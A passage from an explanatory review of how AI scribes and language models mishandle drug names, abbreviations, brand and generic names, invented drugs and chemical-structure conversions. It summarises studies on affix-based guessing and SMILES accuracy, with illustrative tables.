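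The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a case in Britain's health service in which a scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians in California who used a commercial scribe. Several said they had to correct misspelled names of less common medicines, including chemotherapy drugs. Neither source can show how often such errors occur, and clinicians can report only the mistakes they noticed.

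### Correcting a transcript without losing the original

A second language model can repair some transcripts. When O’Kane and colleagues gave GPT-4o Transcribe's output to GPT-5, the share of transcripts with a significant error fell from 53% to 30%. GPT-5 fixed 51 of the 89 significant errors and introduced four new ones. The case reports were already public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

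One successful correction changed "flucocytosine", which is not a drug, to flucloxacillin. Flucytosine is closer in spelling, with only two letters fewer, but it is an antifungal, and the report described a staphylococcal infection, which flucloxacillin treats.

Context helps less when the wrong text also makes sense. In one transcript, 300 mg of aspirin became 75 mg, and doctors use both doses. If a speech recognizer wrote prednisone instead of prednisolone, the rest of the note would usually fit either drug. A corrector can also introduce errors into correct text, as when GPT-5 changed "malformation" to "malignant".

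A list of expected terms can help correct speech recognition errors. In *Dictionary-Augmented Large Language Model Postprocessing for Bilingual Code-Switched Medical Speech Recognition* (Oh, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2026), four nurses read aloud 23,652 Korean nursing notes that contained English medical terms. Correcting the transcripts with a 1,070-entry dictionary and then a language model cut the character error rate from 23.4% to 8.2%. Much of the original error came from English words that the recognizer had spelled in Korean letters, so the improvement doesn't measure how many wrong drugs the method would prevent. The dictionary step also accepted partial matches, which would be risky for similar names such as cycloserine and cyclosporine.

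The patient's record also provides context. Meijer and de Jong describe how a scribe with access to it can match a spoken "diuretic" to the patient's prescription for 20 mg of furosemide. This works for a drug the patient already takes. If the doctor has just switched the patient to a new drug with a similar name, the record contains the old one, and correcting the name to match could undo the doctor's decision. A system should flag the disagreement and leave the name unchanged until someone has checked it.

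It should also keep the recording and the first transcript, with every correction marked. Without them, a reviewer who sees "prednisone" can't tell whether the doctor said it or the software chose it. Menz and colleagues similarly gave pharmacists the full transcript and pictures of the labels along with the finished record. With these, a reviewer could resolve all ten of the video-based scribe's omissions.

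Before an agent acts on a spoken drug name, it should read the name back to the speaker along with what the drug is for. "Cycloserine, for tuberculosis" is much harder to mistake for cyclosporine than the name alone. The dose is worth including too. Xarelto tablets come in strengths of up to 20 mg, so "Xarelto 40 mg" should have prompted a check.

People can still confirm the wrong name. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) tested an app that reads handwritten prescriptions in Bangladesh and asks the user to confirm uncertain names. The author, who was using the app, answered yes to "Relaxo (dantrolene)", a muscle relaxant, when the label read "Rolac 25", a brand of the painkiller ketorolac. The user rejected 18 of the app's 28 suggestions, so the confirmation step caught many wrong guesses, but a suggested name can influence the person checking it.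 When a name is uncertain, it may be better to ask the speaker to spell it or give the drug's use, because there is no wrong suggestion to accept.

Asking users to confirm every drug name would teach them to confirm without thinking. Many speech recognizers can return several candidate transcripts with scores, so an agent can use the scores to ask only when two different medicines remain plausible. The scores need testing first, because software can give a wrong name a high score. The Bangladeshi app accepted "Napa" syrup, a brand of paracetamol, as a morphine product without asking the user.

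### When an abbreviation has two meanings

Chemists use DMF for dimethylformamide, a common laboratory solvent, while doctors use it for dimethyl fumarate, a medicine for multiple sclerosis and psoriasis. Even a perfect transcript of the abbreviation therefore doesn't show which substance the speaker meant.

A language model uses the surrounding words to choose between meanings. The calculation has the same form as the one for speech:

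P(meaning | context) ∝ P(context | meaning) × P(meaning)

The first factor on the right is how well the context fits a meaning, and the second is how common that meaning is overall. A language model doesn't calculate these separately, but the formula explains why it chooses the more common meaning when the context fits both meanings equally well. That answer may look as certain as one backed by good evidence.

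| Text | Likely meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Dissolve the solid in 5 mL of DMF" | Dimethylformamide | Solvent, measured by volume |
| "DMF 240 mg twice daily" | Dimethyl fumarate | A usual dose of the medicine |
| "Order more DMF" | Either | None |
| "MSO4 4 mg IV for pain" | Morphine sulfate | Dose and use both fit |
| "MSO4 4 g IV for pre-eclampsia" | Probably magnesium sulfate | Dose and use conflict with the abbreviation |

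Even a long passage can leave the meaning of DMF unclear. In "we treated the cells with DMF for 24 hours", it could mean dimethyl fumarate or dimethylformamide, and the same laboratory may well stock both. Biologists study the effects of dimethyl fumarate on cells. They also use dimethylformamide to dissolve the compounds they test, and they treat some cells with the solvent alone for comparison.

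In hospital notes, MSO4 usually means morphine sulfate and MgSO4 usually means magnesium sulfate, which doctors give to prevent seizures in pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Someone who adds or drops the *g* can confuse the two drugs. In a general chemical formula, M can also stand for any metal. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, tells staff to write both drug names in full.

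The dose often shows which drug is meant, since doctors order morphine in milligrams and magnesium sulfate in grams. In the last row of the table, 4 g would be a lethal amount of morphine. An agent might reasonably conclude that the *g* is missing from *MgSO4*, but it should still ask, because the dose could be the mistake instead. The patient's condition is a less reliable clue, since a woman in labor with pre-eclampsia may need both drugs.

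*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) tested how well language models expand clinical abbreviations and compared the results with how often each meaning appeared in a body of training text. In the unusual cases it examined, larger models were generally more accurate. For example, the smallest of Meta's older LLaMA models correctly expanded PAC as "post anesthesia care" 60% of the time and the largest did so 89% of the time, although this meaning appeared only an estimated 25 times in the text.

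These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably score higher. But a test with one correct answer per question doesn't measure whether a model recognizes when an abbreviation is ambiguous. For instance, the test's list expands ASA as aminosalicylic acid, but in a list of heart medicines ASA usually means aspirin. "Allergic to ASA" could mean either, so a model should ask which one is meant.

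The safest time to expand an abbreviation is when it enters the system. If the document defines DMF, the agent can use that definition throughout that document, but not in others. It should write the full name beside the original letters, as in "dimethyl fumarate (written as DMF)", so that later readers can tell the original text from the agent's inference. If nothing in the document favors one meaning, the agent should ask before it searches a catalog. A search for "DMF" will probably return a product even if the agent has chosen the wrong meaning, so a result doesn't confirm the choice.

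### From a brand name to a generic name

Nothing in the letters of "Versed" reveals that the drug is midazolam. A model must either have learned the connection or look it up.

In *Reliability of large language model knowledge*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o match the brand and generic names of cancer drugs. The models answered multiple-choice questions on 367 generic-to-brand pairs and 2,516 brand-to-generic pairs. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 97%. GPT-4o scored 97.4% when given the brand name and 94.7% when given the generic name.

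An error rate of 2.6% across 2,516 brand names is about 66 wrong answers. The task was also easier than an agent's usual one, because the options always included the right name.

The same study tested models on 1,000 four-option questions about which drugs interact and found no significant difference in accuracy between brand and generic names. This is little reassurance, because no model got more than 26% right, and guessing would give about 25% with either name. In 2,438 questions about side effects of immunotherapy, the differences between brand and generic names were small.

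*Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that models sometimes fail to use the connection between a brand name and its generic name even when they know it. The researchers replaced generic names with brand names in two sets of medical exam questions, using 525 pairs narrowed down from RxNorm's lists. Physicians removed questions where the replacement changed the meaning, which left 378 from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

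Average accuracy across 23 models fell by about 4 percentage points. Llama-3-70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7% and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%, while two models improved, including Gemini 1 Pro. Yet when asked directly, the larger models matched the same brand and generic names more than 97% of the time.

Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the models had partly memorized the exam questions, which mostly use generic names. They found overlapping text for 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of the MedMCQA questions in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. But this evidence is hard to interpret because accuracy fell more on MedMCQA, the set with less overlap. A model that has memorized a whole question might still answer it correctly after one word changes. Brand names are much rarer in Dolma, with a median of 698 appearances compared with 136,682 for generic names, so the models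 may simply have learned less about drugs under their brand names.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current systems perform. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports a related problem, that models rely too heavily on the name of a Chinese medicine to identify its ingredients. Newer models probably know the major brands better, but local brands will likely remain difficult. In the Bangladeshi prescription study, 26% of the handwritten medicine names were not in the app's brand dictionary.

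A brand name can also refer to more than one product. In the United States, Flomax is tamsulosin, a prostate medicine, but in Italy it has been used for morniflumate, an anti-inflammatory. Companies also sell several products under one brand. When the Bangladeshi app found a brand with several formulations, it combined all their ingredients, so it could warn about a drug that the patient wasn't taking.

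An agent should keep the brand name exactly as the user gave it, note the country where the drug was sold, and look up the ingredients instead of relying on memory. It can show both names in its reply, such as "Flomax (tamsulosin)", and use the generic name for questions about the drug. If a traveler asks for more Flomax and the agent doesn't know where the first box came from, it should ask which ingredient is printed on the label.

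## Telling whether a model knows a drug or is guessing from part of its name

A generic name with an affix gives a language model more information about the drug than a brand name does. A model that has learned what -cillin means can answer a question about ampicillin without knowing anything about that drug in particular. The answer will often be right, but it is more likely to be wrong when the question is about something that differs between drugs of the same class, such as the dose.

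A correct answer about ampicillin therefore doesn't prove that the model knows the drug. Mo and colleagues tried to tell knowledge from guesswork by asking models about drugs that don't exist.

### Questions about invented drugs

The researchers chose one real drug for almost every affix on the American Medical Association's list, 653 drugs in all, and made up two fake drug names for each. For ampicillin, they invented dimicillin, which has a made-up stem and a real affix, and dimiglimto, in which both parts are made up. They searched Google to confirm that no real medicine had any of the invented names.

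Ten models answered two kinds of question. In the multiple-choice version, the model read "What is dimicillin?" and chose among the definition that matches the affix, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". The open questions asked whether the drug was effective and appropriate for a condition the real drug treats. Claude Sonnet 4.5, another language model, then judged whether each open answer treated the drug as real. It matched human judges on 92.3% of 300 test answers.

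Models picked the affix's definition more often for names like dimicillin than for names like dimiglimto. The effect was stronger in the larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Google's Gemini Flash models, probably because they have learned more affixes. On the open questions, two small models with extra medical training, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT, were the most likely to accept fake names, and they often accepted even the wholly invented ones.

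Models also accepted names such as "tablecillin", which attach a drug affix to an everyday word. Asking a model to reason before answering made it more cautious about invented drugs, but also slightly more likely to reject real ones.

According to the paper's main text, few affixes had a reliable effect across ten invented stems, but an appendix describes reliable effects as widespread. In both accounts, the strongest affixes included those of targeted cancer drugs, such as -parib for PARP inhibitors.

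### Splitting a name's effect into parts

Mo and colleagues tested what a model relies on when the drug is real by replacing the stem, the affix or both with made-up letters and measuring how the model's probabilities changed. They labeled each version with two letters, one for the stem and then one for the affix, using R for real and N for nonce (made up). The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

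| Version | Stem | Affix | Example | Probability of the right definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Real | Real | ampicillin | 0.90 |
| NR | Made up | Real | dimicillin | 0.70 |
| RN | Real | Made up | ampiglimto | 0.20 |
| NN | Made up | Made up | dimiglimto | 0.10 |

The total signal is the difference between the real name and the wholly invented one:

total signal = RR − NN = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80

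The affix score is the share of this signal that the affix produces alone, and the stem score is the same for the stem:

affix score = (NR − NN) ÷ (RR − NN) = 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75

stem score = (RN − NN) ÷ (RR − NN) = 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125

The holistic score is the share that appears only when the right stem and the right affix occur together:

holistic score = (RR − NR − RN + NN) ÷ (RR − NN) = 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125

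The three scores always add up to 1. In this example, three quarters of the apparent knowledge of ampicillin would also appear for any name ending in -cillin. A model that knew the drug would have a high holistic score, because changing either half of the name would remove most of the signal.

The researchers repeated the calculation with ten sets of made-up parts for each drug and averaged the results. If the total signal was not reliably above 0.1, they put the drug in a "no signal" group. They classified each remaining drug by its highest score if that score was at least 0.1 above the next highest, and called it mixed otherwise.

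For the open questions, they used the probability that the model would answer "Yes" rather than "No" to estimate whether it treated the drug as real. This measure is rougher because a model can recognize a drug and still answer "No" if it rates the drug as unsuitable for the condition.

### How many drugs the models guessed

The scores require access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. Mo and colleagues therefore calculated the scores for only three open models: OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meditron3-7B, a version of the Qwen model with extra medical training. Each has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

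| Model and question type | Affix | Holistic | Stem | Mixed | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 11 | 23 | 384 |
| OLMo, open | 80 | 172 | 34 | 33 | 334 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 9 | 31 | 250 |
| Qwen, open | 110 | 187 | 60 | 38 | 258 |
| Meditron3, multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 9 | 46 | 242 |
| Meditron3, open | 39 | 97 | 23 | 20 | 474 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the models depended mainly on the affix for 18% to 32% of the drugs. A model can answer these questions correctly knowing only the class that the affix indicates, because the right option is the definition of the affix and the wrong ones describe unrelated drugs. On the open questions, which named a condition, all three models depended mainly on the affix for fewer drugs.

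The "no signal" group is large and covers more than one kind of failure. In the multiple-choice test, OLMo gave the right definition the highest probability for only 23.8% of these drugs, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had probably learned very little about them. On the open questions, 474 drugs fell into this group for Meditron3 because it accepted nearly every name as a medicine, which gave real and invented names similar results.

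Accuracy alone would not have revealed which answers were guesses. OLMo gave the right definition the highest probability for 88.2% of the holistic drugs and 86.6% of the affix-dependent ones, and the gaps for the other two models were similarly small. A model can therefore score well on a test of drug classes even for drugs it knows only by their endings.

The drug list has one example per affix, so it gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. The 18% to 32% figure therefore does not estimate how often models guess about the medicines people take.

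### Rare drugs and the affix

The research institute Ai2 publishes the training text of its OLMo model, so the researchers could count how often each drug's name appeared in it. Of the 653 names, 37 never appeared and 28 appeared at least a million times.

The holistic score rose with a drug's frequency on both kinds of question, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.19. The affix score fell with frequency on the multiple-choice questions (−0.21) but was not significantly correlated with it on the open ones (−0.06). Only the multiple-choice results support the summary in Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) that dependence on the affix is greater for rarer drugs. Even that link is weak, since a correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in the rankings.

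It still makes sense that a model would rely more on the ending of a drug name it has seldom seen, because it has little else to go on. It can learn facts about a drug whose name appears in thousands of articles. Mo and colleagues also tested versions of OLMo saved during training and found that it connected affixes with drug classes before it had reliable associations for individual drugs.

### When the answer describes another drug

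Guessing a drug's class does little harm if the model stops there. Adding details is riskier, because the model has to take them from something other than knowledge of the drug. Mo and colleagues give four examples of OLMo's answers to open questions.

| Drug | Affix score | Holistic score | OLMo's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| antazoline | 2.27 | −1.52 | Gave naphazoline's mechanism |
| seliciclib | 1.43 | −0.52 | Mixed facts from several -ciclib drugs |
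| minocycline | 0.21 | 0.76 | Described the right drug |
| zolpidem | 0.13 | 1.22 | Described the right drug |

An affix score can exceed 1 when the model is more likely to answer yes for an invented name than for the real drug with the same ending. Antazoline's score of 2.27 suggests that OLMo treated names with that ending as a type of drug and had learned little about antazoline itself.

OLMo was asked whether antazoline works for allergic conjunctivitis, an eye inflammation that antihistamines relieve. It answered that antazoline constricts blood vessels and does nothing about the underlying allergy, then recommended antihistamines instead, although antazoline is one. It also warned about raised blood pressure, which fits naphazoline.

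The affix may have contributed to this mistake. Naphazoline and the common nasal decongestants oxymetazoline and xylometazoline all end in -azoline and narrow blood vessels. Antazoline has the same ending but works differently, so a model that generalizes from the familiar -azoline drugs will get antazoline wrong.

Seliciclib is an experimental cancer drug. The affix -ciclib marks drugs that block a family of enzymes called cyclin-dependent kinases (CDKs), and OLMo correctly described seliciclib as one of these drugs. But it said seliciclib blocks CDK4 and CDK6, the targets of the approved breast cancer drugs palbociclib and ribociclib, when seliciclib mainly acts on other CDKs. It also listed breast cancer trials for seliciclib with names that resemble those of ribociclib's trials, and gave it the code name ABT-199, which belongs to venetoclax, a leukemia drug from another class.

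Some errors occurred despite high holistic scores. OLMo correctly described zolpidem as a sleeping pill but called its extended-release form "Zolpimistine", a name that appears to be made up.

The researchers chose these four cases as illustrations, so the cases can't show how often a model mixes up real drugs. For invented drugs, two annotators checked every claim in 70 responses that had accepted the drug as real. In 22 responses, every claim was true of some real drug, and another 33 mixed such claims with made-up ones. The models often attached real facts to an invented name by presenting it as a brand name or alias of an existing medicine. An agent that did this could find that medicine in a catalog and end up with the wrong substance.

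### Explanations and doubt as warning signs

Asking a model to explain its answer may not reveal that it guessed from part of the name. Mo and colleagues gave the three small models 70 affix-dependent drugs and 70 invented names with the same affixes, and asked them to choose a definition for each and give their reasons. For the real drugs, the models chose the right definition 172 times but mentioned the affix in only seven of those explanations.

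With the invented names, the affix was the only useful clue. The models chose the definition that matched the affix 109 times, but their explanations mentioned the affix in 22 of those cases. OLMo's mentioned it most often, in 12 of 26 cases, and Meditron3's did in two of 42. An explanation that cites the affix is useful for spotting a guess, but one that doesn't cite it is not evidence that the model knows the drug.

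Expressions of doubt were no better as a guide. OLMo expressed some uncertainty in 27.1% of the answers in which it accepted a fictitious drug with a real affix, and in 28.3% of its answers about real drugs. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 1.8% and 5.0%, so discarding its hedged answers would have left nearly all of its errors of this kind.

### Tracing the affix inside the model

The scores show that changing the affix changes the answer. To find where in the model this happens, Mo and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another.

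A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates at each layer. The researchers first ran the model on a name with a real affix, such as dimicillin, and saved these numbers. They then ran it on a wholly invented name and replaced the numbers for one token at one layer with the saved ones. If this made the model more likely to give the answer that fits the affix, the saved numbers carried information about the affix.

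In both OLMo and Qwen, the replacement had a strong effect at the last token of the drug's name, in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the prompt, in later layers. The models thus seem to identify the drug's class while processing its name and use it later to choose an answer. Copying numbers from a name with only a real stem had a much weaker effect.

For affix-dependent drugs, copying from the invented name with the real affix worked about as well as copying from the real drug's name. For holistic drugs, copying from the real name had a larger effect. This supports the scores, because a different method produced the same division. The check is only partly independent, because the experiment included only drugs whose total signal was above 0.1.

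The team also found a single direction in OLMo's internal numbers that they could use to make the model more or less likely to infer a drug's class from the ending of its name. At the strongest setting reported, pushing one way along this direction at layer 8 made the model reject 84% of the invented drugs it had clearly accepted, and pushing the other way made it accept 76% of those it had clearly rejected. Random directions had almost no effect. The test used only invented names, so it doesn't show whether the same adjustment would also make the model reject real drugs.

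### Names that give no clue

Models can accept a nonexistent drug for reasons other than an affix in its name. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models can spot fabricated medicines. According to Mo and colleagues, models mistook the names of Pokémon, the cartoon creatures, for real drugs when they appeared in medication lists. These names weren't made to carry drug affixes, so the models probably accepted them because they were in the lists. A system that reads a patient's medicines may therefore need to check that every entry is a real drug, even those that don't look like drugs.

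Models make similar errors with other medical details. In a Mount Sinai study reported by Medical Economics (2025), six models repeated or elaborated on invented diseases, laboratory values and clinical signs in up to 83% of simulated cases. A warning in the prompt reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

Models differ widely in how readily they accept invented names. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up species names and told them they could answer "NA" if they didn't know a species. Across all the models, 33.6% of answers assigned a category to a species that doesn't exist. The worst model, the small Llama 3.2 3B, did so for 92% of the names, while GPT-5-nano, also a small model, did so for 0.5% and GPT-5 for 2.5%. The test covered bacteria, not drugs, but the results suggest that a high error rate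 is avoidable and that developers should test the specific model they use.

Newer models still fill gaps with wrong drug names. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark 1.2 and Claude Opus 5 on images of Indian outpatient prescriptions. Each model fabricated between 446 and 600 medication details over about 600 runs. Most were wrong generic names. The prescriptions never printed the generic names, so the models had to infer them. Brand names have no affix to reason from, so these mistakes probably have a different cause from OLMo's answer about antazoline. The remedy is the same, though. A system that can't establish the generic name should leave the field empty or look it up.

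### The missing test on known look-alikes

A brief literature search found no study that tested models by asking about both drugs in the FDA and ISMP pairs that Karet scored and checking whether the models attributed facts about one drug to the other. Gallifant and colleagues instead gave models the same drug under two names.

Mo and colleagues' results can't fill the gap. They tested one drug per affix, mostly against made-up names, and never compared two similar real names. They also studied only one kind of similarity, a shared affix, which most of the closely spelled pairs in Bryan and colleagues' sample did not have.

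Models may confuse different pairs of drug names than people do. Metformin and metronidazole start with the same three letters, which could mislead someone choosing from an alphabetical menu. But -formin and -nidazole mark different classes, so a model that relies on affixes should tell the two apart. Such a model is more likely to confuse lorazepam and diazepam, because it relies on the ending they share. If so, a developer who tests only the published pairs could miss some of the model's worst confusions. This is a prediction from the affix results, and no one seems to have tested it.

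### When a guess from the affix is useful

Affixes are meant to support this kind of guess, and Ai2 notes that a model's reliance on them isn't necessarily a problem. A new medicine may not appear in a model's training text. If a nurse asks about an unfamiliar drug ending in -cillin, "probably a penicillin antibiotic" is more useful than no answer, especially if the patient is allergic to penicillin.

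The answer should make its basis clear. For dimicillin, a good reply would say that the ending suggests a penicillin, but that the model has no record of a drug by that name and the user should check the spelling. This gives the nurse a reason to be cautious about the allergy without suggesting that the drug exists.

A correct guess about a drug's class is not enough to choose a dose. Lorazepam and diazepam are both benzodiazepines, but 1 mg of lorazepam has roughly the same effect as 5 to 10 mg of diazepam. Trial results, approved uses and interactions also vary within a class, so a model working only from the affix should not supply them.

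Calculating Mo and colleagues' scores requires the model's probabilities, but someone using a commercial model without access to them can try a simpler version of the test. They can ask for a detail that varies within the class, such as the usual dose of ampicillin, then ask the same question about dimicillin in a new conversation. If the model gives a dose for dimicillin just as confidently, its answer about ampicillin needs checking against a reference. If it rejects dimicillin, that is a better sign, but its ampicillin dose could still be wrong.

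## Converting between common names, IUPAC names and SMILES

A model that can give the usual dose of ampicillin may still write the wrong structure for it. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, asked ten models simple questions about chemicals. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, got about 90% of the questions about properties right, but no model scored above 56.6% on converting common names to SMILES.

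An agent often needs this conversion because much chemistry software takes a structure as its input.

### What each conversion requires

Resorcinol and hydroquinone are common laboratory reagents that doctors also use in skin treatments. Each is a benzene ring with two hydroxyl (OH) groups, and they differ only in where the second group is attached.

| Common name | IUPAC name | SMILES |
|---|---|---|
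| Resorcinol | benzene-1,3-diol | `Oc1cccc(O)c1` |
| Hydroquinone | benzene-1,4-diol | `Oc1ccc(O)cc1` |

Converting a common name depends on recall, because the word "resorcinol" doesn't give the positions of the two groups.

The rules for writing an IUPAC name from a structure require choosing a parent structure, naming the groups attached to it, and numbering their positions. These numbers, called locants, should be as low as possible. For resorcinol, the parent structure is benzene. Counting along resorcinol's SMILES string puts the hydroxyl groups on ring atoms 1 and 5, but counting the other way around the ring gives 1 and 3, so the name is benzene-1,3-diol.

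Writing SMILES is mostly a matter of keeping track of atoms, rings and branches. For a six-membered ring, the writer lists the ring atoms in order, puts each side group in parentheses after the atom it is attached to, and closes the ring at the sixth atom. In a larger molecule, several rings and branches can be open at once, and miscounting by one atom changes which molecule the string describes.

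Language models can miscount the atoms in a SMILES string. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) asked models to count the carbon atoms in 50 SMILES strings, each with between 3 and 27 carbons. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, got 4% right. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini got between 70% and 92% right, depending on how much reasoning it did.

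### A valid string for the wrong molecule

Changing the 3 in benzene-1,3-diol to a 4 turns the name of resorcinol into the name of hydroquinone. In SMILES, moving a single `c` from before the group in parentheses to after it does the same. The result is a valid string for a real chemical, so a program that checks only validity will accept it. Checking the molecular formula or weight won't catch the error, because the two compounds have the same atoms.

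Replacing a character can also produce another real compound. The SMILES string for acetic acid is `CC(=O)O`, and changing the last letter to C gives acetone, `CC(=O)C`. Checking the molecular formula would catch this mistake.

A validity check tests whether the string follows SMILES grammar and whether each atom has a possible number of bonds. It rejects `Oc1cccc(O)c`, because the ring never closes, and `CC(=O)(=O)O`, because one carbon has six bonds. It doesn't test whether the string represents the molecule the user wanted.

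In *LlaSMol*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) measured validity and correctness separately when models converted PubChem IUPAC names to SMILES. They tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on up to 500 names each. They also trained their own models on a large set of chemistry examples, some of them using SELFIES, a notation in which any sequence of symbols gives a valid molecule. The table's last column is the difference between the first two.

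| Model | Valid | Right molecule | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 3.3% | 80.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.2% | 17.7% | 72.5% |
| Molinst, an earlier chemistry model | 96.2% | 0.0% | 96.2% |
| LlaSMol (Mistral version), SMILES | 99.6% | 70.1% | 29.5% |
| LlaSMol (Mistral version), SELFIES | 100.0% | 47.7% | 52.3% |

Molinst produced a valid string for almost every name, but none was correct. The SELFIES result shows that guaranteeing valid output doesn't make the answers more accurate. All of these models are old, but even with a much better model, a valid string is weak evidence that the molecule is the right one.

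### How accuracy has changed

Early language models could hardly do these conversions. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?*, tested five models on 100 molecules from PubChem. None wrote a correct IUPAC name from SMILES. GPT-4 did best at converting IUPAC names to SMILES, with a score of 1.4%. STOUT, a neural network trained only to translate between the two notations, scored 55% on the first task and 70% on the second.

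Strict marking doesn't explain the early failures. The early tests accepted only the name on record, although a molecule can have several correct names. In their 2025 study, Runcie and colleagues accepted any name that OPSIN, the rule-based converter, turned back into the right structure. GPT-4o still failed to name any of their 100 molecules.

Reasoning models did much better on the same 100 molecules. o3-mini correctly named 10% of them at its lowest reasoning setting, 18% at the middle one and 29% at the highest, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named 35% to 44% at its highest settings. The molecules came from ZINC, a database of drug-like compounds. The researchers excluded charged molecules, rare ring systems and molecules with more than 30 non-hydrogen atoms, and removed the markers that show how atoms are arranged in space.

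o3-mini also sometimes named a molecule correctly from one SMILES string but not from another string for the same molecule. Its overall score was similar when the researchers listed the atoms in a random order, but at the highest setting it correctly named only 16 molecules from both versions, compared with 29 from the standard strings alone.

A year later, Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 on 9,201 molecules that PubChem had added between October and December 2025, after the model's release. None were salts, and each had 10 to 30 non-hydrogen atoms and up to three rings. With a low reasoning setting and no tools, GPT-5 converted 43.7% of IUPAC names into the right SMILES and 43.5% of SMILES strings into a correct IUPAC name.

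The researchers also had GPT-5 write the molecules in MolJSON, a format they created that lists atoms and the bonds between them. Accuracy rose to 92.3% when the input was SMILES and to 71.0% when it was an IUPAC name. GPT-5 could therefore work out most structures from SMILES, and many of its naming errors came from naming a structure it had already worked out.

Hu and colleagues' questions began with a common name, so they tested recall. The ten models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave the right IUPAC name 44.5% to 78.8% of the time and the right SMILES 29.4% to 56.6% of the time. Only 30 of the test's 50 questions concerned structures, split between naming and SMILES, so each question accounts for at least three percentage points of a score. Each model answered every question eight times, which reduces the effect of chance but does not increase the number of molecules tested.

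| Study | Molecules | Conversion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2023 | 100 from PubChem | SMILES to IUPAC | 0% (all five models) |
| Guo and colleagues, 2023 | 100 from PubChem | IUPAC to SMILES | 1.4% (GPT-4) |
| Runcie and colleagues, 2025 | 100 from ZINC | SMILES to IUPAC | 29% (o3-mini), 35–44% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Runcie and colleagues, 2026 | 9,201 new to PubChem | SMILES to IUPAC | 43.5% (GPT-5) |
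| Runcie and colleagues, 2026 | 9,201 new to PubChem | IUPAC to SMILES | 43.7% (GPT-5) |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | Part of a 30-question set | Common name to IUPAC | 44.5–78.8% (ten models) |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | Part of a 30-question set | Common name to SMILES | 29.4–56.6% (ten models) |

The rows are not directly comparable because the molecules and scoring methods differ. The scores for common names may be higher partly because many web pages print a well-known compound's common name beside its IUPAC name, so a model can memorize the pair. It has to work out the name of a molecule added to PubChem after the model was trained.

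All the general-purpose models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. A brief literature search found no conversion scores for general-purpose models released in 2026, which probably do better. Specialized models have improved a good deal since LlaSMol. On the same test tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model described in *BioMatrix* (2026) converted 92.8% of IUPAC names into the correct SMILES, but wrote the recorded IUPAC name for only 55.2% of SMILES strings.

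### Four ways to get the structure wrong

Conversion errors can be grouped by what changes in the molecule. The examples in this table are illustrations, not answers from a study.

| Error | Intended | Written instead | Same formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong position | resorcinol | hydroquinone | Yes |
| Wrong chain length | hexane (six carbons) | heptane (seven carbons) | No |
| Wrong ring fusion | anthracene (three rings in a line) | phenanthrene (three rings with a bend) | Yes |
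| Better-known relative | prednisolone | prednisone | No |

None of these studies reports how often each kind of error occurs, but some of their tests show where models have trouble.

In their 2025 study, Runcie and colleagues tested how well o3-mini handles atom positions in names. They asked it to name simple ring systems with three halogen atoms (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine) attached, using 20 molecules for each ring system. The model got at least 80% right on benzene and pyridine, which have one ring, but only about 20% on naphthalene and quinoline, in which two rings share a side.

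In another test, the researchers attached six different chemical groups to a benzene ring and had o3-mini name 30 such molecules. It got about 80% right at its medium and high reasoning settings. It could therefore recognize and name the groups fairly well, and had more trouble numbering fused rings.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, GPT-4 gave a small ester a name based on a seven-atom chain, when the correct name is based on a four-carbon chain. GPT-4 also made simpler counting mistakes, such as giving the formula C9H10N4O2 for a molecule with eight carbons.

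GPT-5 also had trouble with fused rings, particularly in IUPAC names. In the 2026 study, Runcie and colleagues asked how many bonds separated two halogen atoms in a molecule, which requires an accurate picture of the structure. Given IUPAC names, GPT-5 answered 96.9% of questions correctly for molecules without fused rings and 66.2% for those with them. With SMILES, the figures were 94.8% and 89.3%. The drop was much larger with names, so most of the difficulty came from the way IUPAC names describe fused rings.

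A model is most likely to substitute a similar, better-known compound when it converts from a common name, because it has to recall the structure. Prednisone and prednisolone differ by two hydrogen atoms, and text about either drug often mentions the other. A researcher could estimate how often models make such substitutions by looking up each wrong structure in a database and counting those that belong to a similar drug with a more familiar name.

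### What rule-based software can do

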